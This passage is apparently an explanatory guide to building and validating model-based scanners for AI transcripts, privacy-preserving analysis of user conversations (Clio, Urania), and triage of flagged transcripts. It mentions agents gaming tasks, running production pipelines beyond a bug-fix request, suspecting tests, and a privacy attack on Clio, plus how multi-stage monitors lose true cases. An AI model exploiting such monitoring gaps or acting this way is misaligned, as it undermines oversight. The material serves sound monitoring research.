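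Sometimes the scanner refuses to grade a transcript, replying "I cannot assess this", for example, and the software may then record the transcript as clean. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* includes sample code for a custom scanner that flags a transcript only if the first word of the model's reply is "yes". A refusal therefore counts as a "no", as does a reply that continues the exercise in the transcript instead of grading it. Scout's standard scanner prompts the model again when a reply has the wrong format, and it records refusals in an error field. Evaluators should report transcripts that the scanner refused to grade as unscanned, because if those are the most alarming ones, counting them as clean could make the evaluation look cleaner than it was.

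Dubois and colleagues recommend asking the scanner for an explanation before its verdict, partly because this can improve its reasoning. They expect less benefit with models that already reason before they answer. Consistent with this, Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that reducing models' reasoning effort from medium to low did not change how accurately they graded exam answers. With current models, the explanation is probably most useful to the person checking the flag, who can use it to see whether the scanner misunderstood the rubric.

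The explanation should point to the evidence. Meridian Labs has a scanner that looks for agents that suspect they are being tested. Its prompt asks for quotations with message numbers, and for a note of whether the suspicion appears only in the agent's private reasoning. The scanner may list only details that the agent mentioned, not others that the scanner finds suspicious. The prompt also defines the answer "unsure" to mean that the agent was unsure, not the scanner. Without that definition, the label would mix agents that wondered about a test with transcripts that the scanner found hard to judge. Quotations do little to help reviewers check negative verdicts, because the scanner has found no passage to quote.

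Even a clear rubric can fail if the scanner lacks information about what the task allows. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, Mohl and colleagues' scanners flagged missing Python packages, although installing them is part of the task. On CVE-Bench, the scanners flagged almost every run for access to hidden information, although the tasks involve looking for it.

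Scout can add the score, any error message and other task details to the prompt, much as CAISI did for its cheating scanner. However, including the score could bias a scanner that looks for refusals. If the prompt shows that the agent failed, the scanner may be more likely to flag a refusal, and the evaluator could then no longer fairly test whether refusals explain the failures.

Dubois and colleagues advise keeping every definition and example in the rubric and using the rest of the prompt only for procedure and format. People and models then apply the same standard. Mohl and colleagues first used the human graders' rubrics as scanner prompts, but later changed the prompts to correct common mistakes. Such changes can give the scanner and the graders slightly different definitions, and some of their disagreements may then come from the wording.

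### When abandoned tasks turned up

The refusal scanner already agreed with human labels about 99% of the time, but the researchers noticed that it handled some cases badly, in which models gave up and claimed that the task was unsolvable or that something was wrong with the test environment. They added this behavior to the definition of indirect refusal and ran the scanner again. They report that the new version distinguished better between kinds of non-compliance.

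AISI had also treated claims of impossibility as soft refusals. This makes sense if the aim is to find attempts that reveal little about an agent's ability, such as those where it gives up early. But these claims are sometimes correct, as when Docent showed that InterCode's environment lacked packages that agents needed. An agent that works for hours, runs into a fault like that and reports it honestly still fits the revised definition, because it has abandoned the task and claimed that it is unsolvable.

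The label matters because each diagnosis calls for a different response. If the agent was unwilling, the evaluator should try other prompts before drawing conclusions about what it can do. If it was unable, the low score stands. If the environment was broken, someone has to repair the test. A better definition might depend on how much the agent tried before it stopped and whether the fault it reported was real. To check the fault, the scanner would need outside information, such as whether any other attempt succeeded in the same environment.

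The researchers found the abandoned tasks while reviewing their validation set, the human-labelled transcripts they used to test the scanner. They then tested the revised scanner on the same set, which Pilditch and colleagues advise against. Mohl and colleagues kept their development and test transcripts separate. They froze their scanners before running them on the test transcripts, and when both sets came from the same benchmark, they used different tasks for each.

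They also had too few examples because their development transcripts contained few clear flaws. They made more by altering tasks and prompts to cause particular flaws, and left these artificial cases out of the final test. Artificial cases let a developer check that a scanner works at all, but they may be easier to spot than natural ones.

### One model or several

Dubois and colleagues recommend using the most recent and capable models, and revalidating the whole scanner whenever the model changes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's second experiment shows why this matters. They gave ten models 600 answers to difficult exam questions, along with the correct answers, and asked whether each answer was right. The models judged correctly 96.5% of the time on average, and changing the prompt rarely made much difference.

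The models varied far more in the kind of mistake they made. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a model's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer. Leniency differed by up to 56.1 percentage points between models, and more detailed prompts lowered it by 28.9 points. A model with 96.5% accuracy makes about 21 errors in 600 judgments, and one such model might mostly accept wrong answers while another mostly rejects correct ones. Similarly, two equally accurate refusal scanners could report different refusal rates for the same agent if one mostly raised false alarms and the other mostly missed refusals.

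The accuracy figure is probably too high. For 553 of the 600 answers, Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the near-unanimous vote of the models they were testing as the correct verdict, so a mistake made by nearly all the models would count as correct.

Running several models on the same transcripts shows where they disagree, and those cases are often worth human review. Mohl and colleagues' two scanner models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, often disagreed, especially about tool failures. Whether one flag is enough or both models must agree depends on how many false alarms the reviewers can handle. Different models can still miss the same problems, so Dubois and colleagues also suggest running text searches alongside the model and reading the transcripts where the two methods disagree.

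### How reasonable choices add up

By this stage, an evaluator has chosen a definition, a unit of text, a type of answer, a prompt and a model, each usually from several sensible options. Four models, three prompts, two units of text and two ways of treating abandoned tasks make 48 possible scanners. Pilditch and colleagues worry that having so many options can lead to findings that nobody can reproduce, a problem they call a "garden of forking paths", a phrase borrowed from statistics.

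AISI's results for model B5 varied widely with the method used. The stock apology appeared in 10% of its transcripts, and a usage-policy warning in 31%. When AISI scanned individual messages on a small set of tasks, B5 showed almost no sign of refusing or giving up. Someone could defend any of these results as a measure of how often B5 failed to cooperate. AISI published all three, so readers can see that they measure different things, but a report that gave only one would look just as reliable.

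*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested how easily the choice of model and prompt can produce a false result when language models label text. In 94.4% of comparisons where there was no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. That figure applies to someone who tries every combination and reports the best one, so an analyst who fixes one combination in advance runs a much smaller risk. Someone who adjusts the prompt until the results look plausible runs a risk somewhere in between, and may not realise it. The paper recommends that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report the results from all of them.

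Pilditch and colleagues designed Transect in a similar way. The user defines a fixed list of categories before analysing the runs they want to compare. Transect stores the definitions and each judging model's identity and individual answers. Pilditch and colleagues advise users to also keep the original transcripts, the selection of runs and the software versions. A second analyst can then rebuild the results from the stored answers without calling a model. Scout keeps similar records, including the scanner's version and settings and the exact version of the code.

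Both tools can cache a model's replies and reuse them to save money, so a repeated analysis may match the first one perfectly because no model read anything the second time. To find out how much the labels vary between runs, an analyst has to start with an empty cache.

Transect also offers a way to test whether a model relies on category names instead of their definitions. The analyst replaces each name with a neutral code, leaves the definitions unchanged, runs the analysis again and compares the labels. Some labels will change by chance, so the analyst also needs to know how much they vary between identical runs. The revised refusal rubric would be a good one to test this way, because "indirect refusal" is an odd name for reporting a broken environment. A model that relies on the name might leave out such cases, even though the definition covers them.

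If the Cybench researchers had fixed their categories in advance, they could not have changed the definition after noticing the abandoned tasks. Researchers can avoid this problem by developing the rubric on one set of transcripts and freezing it for another, but a small evaluation may not have enough transcripts for both. The labels can also be wrong even when the record is complete. If a rubric counts honest reports of a broken environment as refusals, anyone who reruns the scanner with the same settings will probably get the same inflated refusal rate. Only a comparison with independent human labels is likely to expose the mistake.

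## Analysing user conversations without reading them

A developer's staff usually can't check a scanner's verdict on a user's conversation by opening the transcript, as an evaluator can with a test run. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and business plans, and few expect an employee of the developer to read what they wrote. Developers therefore have language models read the conversations, and staff see only counts and descriptions of groups of conversations. The best-documented system of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic published in December 2024 and now calls Anthropic Insights.

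Besides raising privacy concerns, reading conversations is repetitive and sometimes distressing, and people send far more messages each day than any team could read, as Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) point out in *Clio*. They also wanted to find uses and harms that nobody had thought to look for, so they couldn't rely on scanners with fixed rubrics. Clio therefore summarises and clusters conversations, much as evaluators do with test runs, but adds privacy protections.

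### One conversation's path through Clio

In an invented example, a man who runs a bakery with four staff in a village of a hundred people is behind on the rent. He gives Claude the names of the bakery and the landlord and asks for a letter requesting two more months. After three drafts, he asks how to change the date on a bank receipt so that an earlier payment looks on time. Claude declines, and he goes back to the letter.

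Clio first has a small, cheap model (Claude 3 Haiku in the 2024 version) answer a fixed set of questions about the conversation. Anthropic calls the answers facets. One facet must state what the user wants overall in at most two sentences, without names, places or other proper nouns. For the baker, the model might write that the user wanted a letter asking a landlord for more time to pay rent. Other facets record the conversation's language or rate how concerning it is from 1 to 5. The summary may already leave out the receipt. Anthropic's staff found that some summaries of long conversations omitted part of what the user had asked for, although the model usually kept the more harmful requests.

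A second model turns the summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the baker's summary gets numbers close to those of a summary about a tenant's broken boiler, even if the two share few words.

Clio then groups the embeddings with k-means, a standard algorithm. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the points. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until the clusters barely change. Every conversation ends up in exactly one cluster, however unusual it is. Anthropic keeps k secret because someone running a coordinated campaign could use it to work out how small to keep the campaign to avoid detection.

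Clio then discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Suppose the baker's cluster has 900 conversations from 850 accounts, so Clio keeps it. A larger model reads 50 random summaries from the cluster and 50 from just outside it, then writes a short description and a name, such as "Write letters to landlords about rent and repairs". The baker's summary has a one-in-eighteen chance of being among the 50 taken from the cluster.

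Another model then checks the description for private information, again on a scale from 1 to 5. A description scores 1 if it could identify an individual, 3 if it narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people, and 5 if it identifies nobody. Clio removes clusters that score below 3. Anthropic also counts details of small groups as private, so a description mentioning a bakery in a hundred-person village should fail even without a name.

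A large run can produce thousands of clusters, so Clio finally arranges them in a hierarchy. It groups similar clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40, has a model propose broader headings for each neighbourhood, removes duplicate headings, and assigns every cluster to the heading that fits best. It repeats this until the top level has few enough headings to browse. The analyst might find the baker's cluster under "Draft formal letters", see its size and the languages people used, and stop there. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

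### How Anthropic tested it

To test Clio's accuracy on conversations whose topics were already known, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 of them in 15 languages, spread over 20 broad categories. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations, then assigned each cluster to a category. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with about 5% for random guessing. On a second set, about harmful subjects such as drug manufacturing, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that it fell because Claude's tendency to avoid these subjects made the test conversations worse, and because some of the categories overlapped.

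The 94% is good evidence that Clio can measure common topics. But each category had nearly a thousand conversations on average, so the test gives little evidence about whether a topic with only five would show up.

Staff also read 200 real conversations, half from ordinary traffic and half flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Checking the system still required a few people to read some user conversations, which Anthropic allows for limited purposes such as auditing its safety tools.

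For the privacy test, a model rated 5,000 conversations at successive stages. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries. None of the final cluster descriptions scored below 4. These figures depend on the rating model's accuracy. Anthropic had tested the model on 1,237 examples, and it was right 98% of the time. But Anthropic made the private examples by inserting fictional details such as names and addresses into clean descriptions, so the model could still miss less obvious clues.

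Anthropic also compared Clio with the classifiers it already used to catch policy violations. For each cluster in a sample of 500,000 conversations, it compared the average concern score with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the classifiers had flagged some clusters of harmless conversations about improving CVs, security-related programming, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes.

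These mismatches are leads for someone to check. Anthropic treated the concern score as the truth, but a model assigned that score too, and its ranking of the 200 conversations agreed well but not perfectly with people's (a correlation of 0.84). The classifiers didn't necessarily miss the other 69% of the role-play cluster, since some of it may have been harmless. Because the comparison uses cluster averages, it can only expose mistakes that the classifiers make repeatedly on one kind of conversation.

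### Why a minimum size hides rare harms

Clio's minimum cluster size protects individual users, because a description of 900 conversations reveals little about any one of them. The minimum also hides anything that only a few people do. Suppose it is 50 accounts, and 30 people ask Claude how to alter bank receipts. If their conversations form a cluster of their own, Clio discards it.

The 30 may well not form a cluster of their own. As can happen with test runs, the clustering could scatter them among larger clusters whose names don't mention them, in which case lowering the minimum wouldn't help. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

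Anthropic used the tool on 250,000 conversations from a single week for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). About 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% contained requests that broke the company's election rules. If that second percentage applies to the full sample, it represents about five conversations. Asking a yes-or-no question about every conversation can find five cases, but they would be far too few to form a cluster.

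At that rate, Anthropic would need 2.5 million conversations to expect 50 cases. That would cost only about $1,200 at the 2024 price, but the 50 cases would still have to be similar enough to be grouped together. They would also have to come from different accounts, so one person asking 50 times would not meet the minimum.

Privacy reviews tend to raise the minimum number of users per cluster. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes how privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people from a set of published clusters. They failed, but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic did not consider this a privacy violation, but it still plans to raise the minimum substantially, which will also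 remove more uncommon behaviour from its research data.

### Who may look at an individual account

Anthropic handles part of this conflict by running a separate version of Clio for its safety staff. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that employees cannot access raw conversations when they use Clio for research, whereas safety staff can trace results back to accounts.

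| | Research version | Safety version |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum cluster size | Yes | No |
| Privacy check on descriptions | Yes | No |
| Link from clusters to accounts | No | Yes |
| Who gets the results | Analysts and, for some studies, the public | A small number of authorised staff |
| Whose conversations | Consumer accounts | Consumer accounts and some developers' traffic |

The safety version is good at finding organised abuse. In one case, Clio grouped conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, so a scanner that judged them one at a time would have had no reason to flag any. Authorised staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated, and removed them. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic doesn't ban accounts automatically for appearing in a cluster, because a cluster may include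 innocent users.

Before the 2024 US elections, safety staff used a narrower search. A model first identified conversations related to US politics or voting, and Clio clustered only those. This makes a small group easier to see because it is no longer mixed in with millions of conversations about code. But someone has to choose the subject first, which loses some of the advantage of an open-ended search.

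Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), users choose whether the company may use their chats to improve its models. If they agree, it keeps those chats for five years. Whatever they choose, the company may analyse conversations flagged for safety review to enforce its usage policy, and may train its safety team's models on them, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026).

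The two versions are also connected. When a research run finds violations, Anthropic passes the aggregated results to its safety team. These results show that a problem exists but don't identify the accounts involved.

### When nobody can check the answer

In spring 2026, Anthropic let outsiders design studies with the tool for the first time. Groups at Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations, and METR studied a similar number from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The researchers wrote the questions, Anthropic ran them, and its staff reviewed every cluster before handing over the results. The staff altered or removed fewer than 5% of the clusters in each study, mostly where a description revealed how users had got around safeguards.

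The pilot showed that bad questions are hard to notice when nobody can read the conversations behind the answers. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. Some questions worked well there but produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which contains less casual and creative use. Anthropic withheld all results from one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled the model.

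Questions about problems are particularly risky because a model asked what Claude did wrong in each conversation will find a fault in every one unless the question allows the answer "nothing". The naming step can then make the fault sound worse, partly because its instructions slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. In Anthropic's example, ordinary legal guidance can become "uncredentialed legal advice". This bias is useful for finding leads, but it makes the names poor evidence of how often harm occurs.

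Anthropic measured the published accuracy figures on questions about topics. It did not validate questions about Claude's behaviour or users' feelings, so the figures don't show how accurately Claude answers those. For example, the Oxford group found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, but Claude rated both the warmth and the mood. If it tends to rate both sides of a friendly conversation as friendly, some of that link may come from how it rates conversations.

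Researchers can test such judgments against an outside measure. METR compared Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take with known times from an earlier study of developers, and found that the two correlated. Anthropic advises researchers not to treat cluster sizes as measures of prevalence, because two runs on the same conversations will produce different clusters. It recommends counting with fixed categories and using clusters to explore what each category contains.

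### OpenAI's fixed categories

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) is OpenAI's study of its own users. According to Harvard, whose business school has a co-author on the study, it covered about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, and no one on the research team saw what users had written. Software first removed personal details. Language models then sorted the messages using only predefined categories, and the researchers checked these classifiers against people's judgments on WildChat conversations. The United Nations University describes a secure environment that ran only pre-approved queries and returned results only for groups of at least 100 users.

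Fixed categories make months easier to compare and leave a model little room to repeat private details in a description. However, they cannot reveal a kind of use that nobody put on the list. A developer who saw a sharp rise in "other" would need a different tool to learn what it consisted of.

### How far the privacy protections can be trusted

OpenAI's system and Clio both depend on models to remove private details, which the models sometimes fail to do. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested what an attacker could learn by adding their own conversations to the data. They ran a local copy of Clio on a thousand public conversations mixed with invented medical ones, and assumed the attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom. With Claude models running the system, the attacker identified the patient's disease in up to 39% of cases, compared with 22% for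 an educated guess from those facts alone.

The attack became much less effective as the data grew. With 100,000 conversations and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it recovered the disease of about 2% of the targets. But the attacker could tell which answers were reliable, and all of those were correct, so the attack would still have exposed a few people's illnesses.

The model that checks descriptions for private information didn't help. Annamalai and colleagues gave it 163 descriptions from which they had recovered a disease, and it rejected none of them. It gave more than half of them the top privacy score. Its explanations were often that the descriptions contained no names and that age and gender were too common to identify anyone, but age and gender were enough when combined with a symptom. Anthropic's test of its checking model used inserted names and addresses, so it may have missed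 this weakness.

Anthropic acknowledged the general risk when the researchers reported it, but considers the attack impractical against its real system. An attacker wouldn't know when a study was collecting data, and the planted conversations would have to be randomly sampled from an enormous volume of traffic and then get past human reviewers. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. They also object that the Imperial College audit assumed an attacker who works only from published results. Both sides seem to accept that the attack would be difficult at full scale, but they disagree about whether that difficulty is enough to protect people's medical histories.

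### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy replaces that judgment with a mathematical limit. Take two sets of conversations, x and x′, that are identical except that one includes the baker's conversation. An analysis M, which adds random noise to its calculations, is differentially private if, for every possible set of results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

and the same holds with x and x′ swapped. In words, the baker's conversation can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance, δ. With ε at 0.1, that factor is about 1.1, so someone studying the results would learn almost nothing about whether he was in the data. With ε at 5, it is 148. The limit holds whatever else the attacker knows, and doesn't require any model to follow an instruction about names.

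*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind built at Google. Like Clio, it starts with summaries and embeddings, but it adds noise when it places the cluster centres and again when it checks each cluster's size against the minimum. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. For the baker, these might be "rent", "landlord", "letter", "business" and "payment". Urania adds noise to each cluster's keyword counts, keeps the most common keywords, and has a model write the cluster's description from those alone. That model never receives a conversation or a summary, so it has no private details to leak.

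Each noisy step uses part of ε, and the parts sum to the total. The table gives the totals for Liu and colleagues' main settings, which they tested on a public set of chatbot conversations. Topic coverage is the share of topics from a simplified, non-private version of Clio that also appeared in Urania's descriptions.

| Setting | Total ε | Largest factor, e^ε | Topic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
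| No privacy noise | unlimited | unlimited | 0.907 |
| Very low privacy | 17 | about 24 million | 0.723 |
| Low privacy | 14 | about 1.2 million | 0.461 |
| Medium privacy | 8 | about 3,000 | 0.271 |
| High privacy | 5 | about 148 | 0.078 |

At the strictest privacy setting, Urania lost more than nine topics in ten, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even at that setting, the formal guarantee is fairly weak, though it describes the worst case and a real attacker might gain much less. Much of the loss came from the clustering, which placed some centres so far from the data that no conversations were assigned to them. Better algorithms could recover part of it. Noise in the keyword counts also matters for small groups. A count at the strictest setting is typically off by about five, which is trivial for a keyword that appears 400 times but overwhelming for one that appears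 three times.

A reader of Urania's descriptions might not notice that topics were missing. A language model judge preferred them to the non-private descriptions in 62–70% of comparisons, and in 64% at the strictest setting. Liu and colleagues suggest that the limited keywords made Urania's descriptions more focused. They could not determine which topics had disappeared, which is what someone looking for harmful use would most need to know.

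Differential privacy requires the results of an analysis to be nearly the same with or without any one conversation. If a single user asks for help with a serious crime, an analysis with a strong guarantee therefore cannot reliably reveal it, and no better algorithm can remove this limit.

Urania's privacy guarantee applies to each conversation separately. If a user returns every week to discuss his rent, his overall protection weakens with each conversation. Liu and colleagues leave user-level protection to future work.

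When Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on Urania, it was much less reliable than on Clio. At an ε of 25, between 15% and 51% of the attacker's confident answers were correct, depending on the models, compared with 100% for Clio. At an ε of 50, the range was 58% to 100%. Both ε values are looser than the four settings with privacy noise in the table, and the researchers chose them for comparison, not as recommendations. Kairouz co-authored both papers, so this isn't an independent endorsement of Urania, although one would expect the result from the mathematics.

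Google has since used the method on its own users' requests to generate and edit images, which often show the users themselves or their families (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, 2026). *SHIP* (2026) proposes a newer alternative and compares it with Urania and other systems that offer strict guarantees.

### Privacy against oversight

There is a case for strict privacy even if staff behave well. If a company keeps conversations so that it can search them later, a thief might steal them or a government might demand them. Users have to trust that the group of authorised staff will stay small, and they have no way to check. If they lose trust in the company, they may stop asking about problems such as illness or debt, which is when some of them most need help. Differential privacy is attractive because its guarantee for published results would hold even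 if the staff who read them were careless or curious. However, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't protect the stored conversations.

The case for oversight starts from the likelihood that the worst misuse is rare. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes attackers who steal a business customer's login details and use its account, which is hard to detect without monitoring the traffic. But Anthropic has agreed to keep none of some business customers' data, and Clio excludes those accounts from both its safety runs and its research. As a compromise, Anthropic proposes to store the data in cloud systems that the customer controls and check it for misuse there. It planned to start introducing this in autumn 2026.

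A few companies hold nearly all the data on how people use AI, and outsiders trying to oversee them mostly see what they choose to publish. The 2026 pilot improved on this by letting researchers choose their own questions and publish unwelcome findings. But Anthropic still selected the partners, ran the analysis and decided which clusters to withhold, so an outsider who suspected that the results omitted a serious harm could not have searched for it independently.

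Much of the research on how people use chatbots is possible under strong privacy protections, because it studies things that thousands of people do. Finding one dangerous conversation requires a record linked to an account, and someone with permission to open that record. Under Anthropic's current rules, nobody is likely to read the baker's letter. But if a classifier flagged his question about the receipt, an authorised reviewer could open the whole conversation, including the names of the bakery and the landlord.

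## Deciding which transcripts people read

A scanner run over tens of thousands of transcripts usually raises more flags than people have time to read. Someone has to decide how strong the evidence must be before a person reads a transcript, which flags to read first, and how much time to keep for unflagged transcripts. These decisions can lose as many true cases as a badly written rubric.

### A threshold or a ranking

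If the scanner gives a score, the simplest rule is for people to read every transcript that scores at or above a threshold, such as 7 out of 10. Lowering the threshold finds more true cases but adds false alarms. The other common rule is to rank the transcripts and read from the top until time runs out. A threshold makes the workload vary from week to week, while ranking changes how serious a transcript must be to get read. A team that always reads the worst 50 will read trivial cases in a quiet week and leave 30 serious ones unread in a week with 80.

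The two rules also require different things of the scanner. To pick out the worst 50 transcripts, it only has to put them in roughly the right order. A rule such as "review everything above 8" also requires its scores to match the rubric. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models scored 2,904 coding transcripts for severity from 1 to 10, and some were much harsher than others. Most of the transcripts came from real coding sessions, into which another model had inserted failures such as leaked passwords and unauthorised deletions.

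In one transcript, a user wanted a bug fixed and some tests written, but the agent ran the whole production pipeline, changing live data in ways that were hard to reverse. The reference score was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 2, Claude Opus 4.8 gave it 5, and GPT-5.5 gave it 7. With a threshold of 8, none of these models would have sent it to a reader.

Ranking the transcripts by score wouldn't have solved the problem either, because GPT-5.5 gave the altered production data a 7 and gave the same score to an agent that had saved a website token in a configuration file. Tokens of that type are public by design, and the reference score for that case was 2.

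The reference scores came from a more elaborate series of models, which matched the judgment of Apollo's staff in 99 of 100 transcripts checked by hand. The study therefore measures agreement with those models, and a few of the reference scores may be wrong. The study still gives evaluators good reason to choose a threshold by reading transcripts that score just above and below it.

Transcripts can be chosen for reasons other than severity. Dubois and colleagues advise sampling critical but uncommon categories, such as conversations about mental health crises, at a higher rate. They also suggest having a scanner rate its confidence, to find cases that are hard to classify. It also makes sense to limit repeats, because if one broken task has produced 200 nearly identical flags, a reader will learn most of what they contain from the first five.

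### Matching the threshold to the purpose

A low threshold for flagging transcripts works well when searching for a rare, serious incident, such as a deleted database, but it can badly distort a comparison of rates.

Suppose model A copies its fix from the version history in 2% of runs and model B does so in 4%. A scanner with a low threshold catches 95% of these runs and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It will flag 11.7% of A's runs and 13.4% of B's, so B appears only slightly worse even though it copies twice as often. With a higher threshold, the scanner might catch 70% of the copying runs and wrongly flag 1% of the others. It would then flag 2.4% of A's runs and 3.8% of B's, which is much closer to the true rates even though it misses more cases.

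The second threshold works better because its missed cases and false alarms nearly cancel in the totals. In 1,000 runs of each model, it misses 6 of A's cases and 12 of B's, and raises about 10 false alarms for each. These errors would stop cancelling if the behaviour became much rarer or more common, and they could create a false difference between the models if the scanner recognised one model's phrasing better than the other's.

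If people read every flagged transcript, they can remove the false alarms, and the low threshold again gives a fair comparison (1.9% against 3.8%). But they would have to read about 250 transcripts from those 2,000 runs. Kirgis and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to decide on their purpose first, and they want a calibrated classifier for studies of which behaviours correlate with success.

### When scanners disagree

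Which transcripts people read depends heavily on whether a flag from either of two scanners is enough or both must flag the transcript. Suppose, as an invented example, that each scanner has 80% recall and flags 5% of benign transcripts, and that their mistakes are independent. For 10,000 transcripts with 100 true cases, the two rules would give these results:

| Rule | Cases flagged | False alarms | Transcripts to read |
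|---|---|---|---|
| One scanner alone | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Either scanner | 96 | 965 | 1,061 |
| Both scanners | 64 | 25 | 89 |

Scanners tend to make some of the same mistakes, so adding a second one usually changes less than it would if their errors were independent. Apollo Research found that models from the same family often erred in the same direction on the same transcripts. The correlation between their errors reached 0.78 among Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Evaluators will therefore usually gain more from a second scanner if it uses another company's model.

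Averaging scores is a compromise between the two rules. Apollo got better results from averaging different models than from running one model repeatedly, because repeated runs reduce random variation but not a model's consistent bias. Adding GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to Opus 4.8 raised the rank correlation with the reference scores only from 0.90 to 0.92, and Apollo chose these three models using the same data it used to measure the gain.

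Averaging models' scores can hide a flag from a single model, as a majority vote can. If three models score a transcript 2, 2 and 9, the average is 4.3, and reviewers probably won't read the transcript.

### Cheap scans first, costly scans second

Apollo's trio costs about $0.89 per transcript, while Gemini 3 Flash, the cheap model Apollo recommends, costs $0.04. Running the trio over 95,000 transcripts would cost nearly $85,000. Running Gemini 3 Flash over all of them and the trio over only the 2,000 most suspicious would cost about $5,600. Most large searches similarly have a cheap first stage and an expensive second one.

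*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses the same design in a live system for blocking jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. When the first classifier flags an exchange, the system sends it to the second classifier instead of refusing the user's request, so the first can flag more freely and can be a weaker, cheaper model. In another study of such systems, Anthropic describes the first stage as filtering out inputs that are "almost certainly safe". It makes sense to choose the first threshold in triage the same way. In its search of 481 million transcripts, Anthropic passed 9.2 million, about 2%, from the first stage to Claude.

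A two-stage search is the "both scanners" rule at a lower price, since a transcript reaches a person only if each stage flags it. Some true cases are also outside the searched set, and readers overlook others. The share of all true cases that people eventually confirm is therefore a product:

coverage × stage-one recall × stage-two recall × readers' recall

Each recall in this formula applies only to the cases that reach that step. For example, stage two might have 80% recall on the cases it receives but do much worse on the ones stage one missed.

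### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator has 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 are true cases, and coverage is 95%. Stage one has 90% recall and flags 2% of benign transcripts. Stage two has 80% recall and passes 10% of the benign transcripts it receives. Readers recognise 95% of the true cases they read and reject every false alarm. If the cases outside the searched set are as common as those inside it, the average results are these:

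| Step | True cases remaining | Benign transcripts remaining | Cases lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 100 | 99,900 | |
| Searched set | 95 | 94,905 | 5 |
| Flagged by stage one | 85.5 | 1,898 | 9.5 |
| Passed by stage two | 68.4 | 190 | 17.1 |
| Confirmed by readers | 65 | 0 | 3.4 |

People read about 258 transcripts and confirm about 65 cases. The other 35 are never found, even though no single step is especially poor. The readers may well think the search is working, because about one in four of the transcripts they open is a true case, compared with one in a thousand at the start.

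Perfecting one step at a time, with everything else unchanged, shows where the largest gain is.

| Improvement | Cases confirmed | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage from 95% to 100% | 68.4 | 3.4 |
| Stage-one recall from 90% to 100% | 72.2 | 7.2 |
| Stage-two recall from 80% to 100% | 81.2 | 16.2 |
| Readers' recall from 95% to 100% | 68.4 | 3.4 |

Stage two has the most room for improvement. Perfecting it would recover nearly half of the missing cases, but few evaluators can raise recall without accepting more false alarms. The crudest way to reach 81 cases is to drop stage two and have people read everything that stage one flagged. They would read 1,984 transcripts instead of 258, or about 106 more for each extra case found. At twenty minutes per transcript, that is 35 hours per extra case. That much reading might be worthwhile for sabotage but probably isn't for copied bug fixes.

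Loosening the threshold at stage two usually adds more confirmed cases per extra transcript read than loosening it at stage one. If a looser stage two raised recall to 90% and let through 20% of benign transcripts, people would read 457 transcripts and confirm 73 cases, or about 24 extra transcripts for each extra case. If stage one were loosened instead, to 95% recall and 5% false alarms, people would read 547 transcripts and confirm fewer than 69 cases. Even that estimate is probably too optimistic, because the extra cases would be ones that were hard to detect at stage one, and they might be hard to detect at stage two as well.

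These comparisons depend on the invented error rates, so an evaluator would have to measure each stage before deciding which to change.

### How much a second stage can discard

Developers also use multi-stage searches to monitor their own staff's AI agents. They test these searches with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to include the kind of harm a misaligned model might cause. Later filters can discard transcripts that the monitors flag, so GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* objects that Anthropic has reported how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how often those attacks reach a person. In the worked example, a developer who published only the stage-one figure would report 90% recall for a process that finds 65% of cases.

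GovAI wants companies to publish the share of model outputs they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. An outsider could use these figures to do roughly the multiplication above, provided the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

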